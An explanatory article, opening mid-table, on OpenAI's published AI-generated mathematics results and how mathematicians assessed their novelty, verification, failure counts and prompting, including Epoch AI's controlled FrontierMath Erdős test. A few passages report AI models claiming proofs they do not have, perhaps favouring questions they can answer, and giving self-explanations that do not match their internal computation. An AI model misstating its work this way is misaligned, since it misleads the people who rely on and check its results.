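| Special cases solved | about 100 | 27% of the 372 |
| Settled by a counterexample | 78 | 21% of the 372 |
| Complete proof in Lean | about 156 | 42% of the 372 |

OpenAI published only the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so the 9% isn't quite a success rate. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly to cost $100 to $1,000.

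Most results followed one fixed procedure. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists two exceptions, one on the Riemann zeta function and one on the Hodge conjecture. The zeros of the zeta function determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, and the Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. The new zeta function paper, probably the most celebrated in the release, proves that none has a real part above 7/8. Earlier results had excluded only a region next to the line where the real part is 1, and that region narrows toward the line as the imaginary part grows. The proof has been checked in Lean, and someone outside OpenAI has repeated the check.

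OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the release. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction in the other two that depended on it, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports. The company revised 14 more. It says its own audit found the problems, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says outside experts detected the error.

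That Infobae article, published on 29 November, still gave the formally checked share as 42% and the number of withdrawals as three. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* put the checked share at about a third. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Reading the manuscripts takes people a long time. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field soon after the release. He found only seven of them relevant and only one formally checked, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

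Machines may finish the rest first. Quanta Magazine reports that in September a group of Anthropic's agents took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer could check. By November, Anthropic said it could do this in 30 hours.

Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the statement somebody typed in, so people still have to check that the statement matches the original problem. For example, Lean gives 0 when it divides the whole number 1 by the whole number 2, so a careless "1/2" in an exponent could turn a hard theorem into an easy one. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the typed statements matched the original problems. They thought the risk was small for the zeta result, whose statement takes only nine lines and uses a standard definition.

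### Was the answer already published?

A correct proof rules out copying only if no earlier text contains the answer, and OpenAI had already been wrong about this once. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a manager at the company, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misinterpretation" of his website, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. He lists a problem as open when he personally doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had retrieved published solutions that he had missed, which was useful, but it hadn't produced new ones.

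The evidence that the unit-distance result is new is much stronger. Noga Alon, who often heard Erdős lecture on the problem, believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about it. Most of them expected the conjecture to be true. It is therefore very unlikely that an earlier disproof was overlooked.

But mathematicians had already built the towers of number fields that the model's proof required, and had used similar ones in coding theory and sphere packing. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine, points out that the model's paper failed to cite closely related ideas. She says that readers would normally take this to mean that a human author didn't know the earlier work, but that a language model is in some sense familiar with all of it.

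A result is also harder to call new when people had recently made partial progress on the problem. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on problems that, according to OpenAI, had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. One concerned the soficity problem, a question about groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Scientific American reported that the initial press release seemed to ignore two crucial earlier papers. The mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio argued that those papers show people had not been stuck on the problem, though he thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in the paper itself.

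A literature search can't find unpublished ideas. After OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result in September, an academic working on the problem suggested that the model might have drawn on his unpublished work, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. OpenAI denies this. Outsiders can't settle such a dispute without knowing what text the model could access.

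### Patience or new ideas?

Bloom was less surprised by the May result once he saw that the model had generalised Erdős's construction. He thinks people missed it because it was unlikely that a good mathematician would spend a lot of time on the problem, try seriously to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, expect other number fields to help, and know enough class field theory to finish. If one good mathematician in ten met each of these conditions, and the conditions were independent, one in 10,000 would meet all four. Bloom credits the model with "superhuman levels of patience" and a command of a vast range of techniques.

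Sawin explains why patience was necessary. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose another number field and take larger and larger sets of points in it. This gives the same bound whichever field one chooses, so nothing suggests changing the field will help. The bound improves only when the field itself keeps growing. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, once looked for a counterexample using many fields of limited size. He thought of letting the size grow but found the idea intimidating, because the calculations are long and such attempts often fail.

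Wood believes that a group of experts like the nine would have found the counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent studying the model's proof. Nobody can test this now, and she adds that nobody had a particular reason to assemble such a group. Litt similarly notes that people choose a few questions and try to understand them deeply, while the best autonomous results so far have come from running models through whole lists of problems. On this view, some famous problems had short solutions that specialists missed because they shared a wrong belief or didn't know the relevant field.

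Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, suggests a way to measure how far a proof is from what experts already know. Imagine the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints take $k$ bits to write down and the expert then needs time $t$, the difficulty is roughly

$$2^{k}+t,$$

because an expert without hints could try all $2^k$ possibilities. A surprising hint should count for more. If experts had given a 5% chance that the conjecture was false, "look for a counterexample" would be worth $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3 bits. This is the cross-entropy loss of the experts' prediction, measured in bits instead of nats.

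The next hints would be to generalise the standard construction and then to try fields of increasing size. If these were worth 3 and 8 bits, the total would be about 15 bits, or 41,000 combinations. That is far too many for a person to try, but perhaps not for a machine. Gowers guesses that the real series of hints is fairly short. He suspects that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution to a related Erdős problem would need a much longer series, because several of its ideas had no obvious connection to the problem. If that series were worth 40 bits, there would be about a trillion combinations.

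This is why Gowers was relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, but a proof would probably have required a major new idea. Still, he called the result a milestone and expected models to solve problems that would be harder to explain away. By October, only about a fifth of OpenAI's published results were counterexamples, so lucky constructions can't account for most of them. This doesn't show that the other proofs needed long series of hints.

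The zeta result shows that a theorem can be surprising even when its method is less so. Leech and colleagues report that Frank Calegari, a number theorist, said nobody had imagined proving it without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Yet the paper containing the proof describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. It also proves a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers by ruling out those with certain factors. Combining existing methods can clearly produce major advances in mathematics.

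Newport thinks the model applied and extended known techniques systematically, and compares such systems to software that lets architects attempt more daring buildings. Arul Shankar, one of the nine, credits current models with "original ingenious ideas". Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* relays from Sky News a comparison by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in which someone who has spent a lifetime learning to survive in a rainforest discovers a huge resort next door, with a helipad and heated pools. The comparison illustrates how much easier the systems make the work, whether or not their ideas are original.

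Shankar reports that a significant majority of the model's thoughts went into looking for a counterexample to the conjecture. The model moved quickly through ideas from many fields and became methodical once it reached the crucial one. The direction of this search is the evidence that bears most directly on prediction, because most experts believed the conjecture, and a model that matched what they would write about it would mostly have tried to prove it. If nothing in the prompt pushed the model toward a disproof, it behaved differently on this problem from the people who had written about it. Later training could explain the difference if it had rewarded attempts at constructions. A prompt that invited a disproof could explain it too, and would make the model's behaviour much easier to reconcile with ordinary prediction.

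### Hoel's demand for controls

In The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel accepts that the disproof is historic but objects that it doesn't show the new model is more capable than earlier ones. Showing that would require testing whether earlier models could have done the same. Without such tests, the success could be due to a large search across Erdős's problems, better prompting, or something unusually easy about this one.

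Hoel asked because the mathematician Xiao Ma had reportedly led GPT-5.5 Pro, which was already public, to the same disproof. Hoel read the transcript and found few hints. Ma told the model that a disproof was known, asked it for a few profound ideas, then asked it to expand on one. Hoel compares the new model to Dumbo, the cartoon elephant who believes he needs a magic feather to fly. Perhaps the older model could solve the problem too, if someone told it that a solution existed.

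By Gowers's measure, though, those hints gave the model information. The first revealed the direction that most experts had missed. If the model had offered five ideas and Ma had picked the right one, that choice would add another 2.3 bits. The disproof was also public by then, so a clean test would have to keep the model from looking it up. Noam Brown, who leads OpenAI's work on reasoning, replied that the new model makes such discoveries easier. That could be true even if the old model was capable of them.

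A proper control would test several models many times on the same problem, with the same prompt and budget. OpenAI published a chart of how often its models solve the unit-distance problem with different amounts of computing. This helps for one problem that the company already knew a model could solve, but the chart doesn't show how many other problems the model failed to solve.

Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, complained of "a numerator but not a denominator", meaning that successes were reported without the failures. Willison (2026) noted the same gap after the ten results in August. The number of failures also affects how far accepted proofs can be trusted. Suppose a model writes proofs for 4,000 problems, 300 right and 3,700 wrong, and reviewers accept all the right ones and one in 50 of the wrong ones. Then 74 of the 374 accepted proofs, about a fifth, will be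 wrong. Wood has found that models often claim proofs they don't have, and she warns that it will often be easier for them to convince people than to be right.

OpenAI reported in October that its model had solved 372 out of 4,000 problems, but Sutherland wants the company to publish the unsolved ones as well. Several mathematicians suggested to Scientific American that the model had posed some of the questions itself, because they were too specific, or too contrary to expert opinion, for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of them. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this, according to Infobae. If the mathematicians are right, the model may have favoured questions it could answer, which would change what the success rate means.

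The prompts matter because they can contain part of the solution. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Sutherland advises treating this claim as unverified until others can run the model. Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the results. Zvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, quotes an instruction to produce a full solution even if the problem is "open". This is weaker than Ma's hint that a solution existed, but it could also make a model less likely to give up.

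Mathematicians could see from the full reasoning how many approaches failed before one worked, and which earlier papers the model relied on. But OpenAI released only an abridged version for the unit-distance problem and summaries for the same ten results in October. Even a complete transcript might not match the computation inside the network, just as Claude's explanation of how it did addition didn't match its internal computation. As long as OpenAI keeps the base model private, nobody outside the company can test whether reinforcement learning gave the system new solutions or made rare ones common.

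### A fixed budget and a known denominator

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, designed FrontierMath Erdős to answer some of these complaints. Bloom chose 68 of his favourite unsolved Erdős problems, which he considered significant and difficult. Nobody had published a solution to any of them as of August 2026. Each model got one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. It could consult a stored collection of mathematics papers but not the internet, and it had to produce a proof or disproof that passed a check in Lean.

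In the results published on 1 September, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and changes to the setup, and it solved three more. The table covers all of Astra's attempts at the five problems.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
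|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

This comes close to the control that Hoel asked for. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten attempts, so its two successes in the official run weren't luck. The four other models each tried both problems once under the same rules, and all eight attempts failed. If each attempt had an even chance of success, all eight would fail only about 0.4% of the time. But one failure per problem doesn't show that an older model would never succeed, and Epoch AI didn't give the older models hints like Ma's.

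Counting the failures also raises the apparent cost of a discovery. The successful attempts cost between about $50 and $1,400 each, but all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. The other 63 problems got 172 attempts in total, with most getting between two and five, and none were solved. OpenAI's figure of three hours per result might need the same correction. If its failures used as much computing as its successes, each published result took about 32 hours.

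A score of 3% doesn't contradict the 9% in October, because the problems, models and rules were different. Epoch AI's test is also harder because it requires a Lean proof within the budget, a requirement that has little to do with having ideas. The unit-distance disproof might well have failed this test, since a Lean version that derived everything from first principles took 1.2 million lines.
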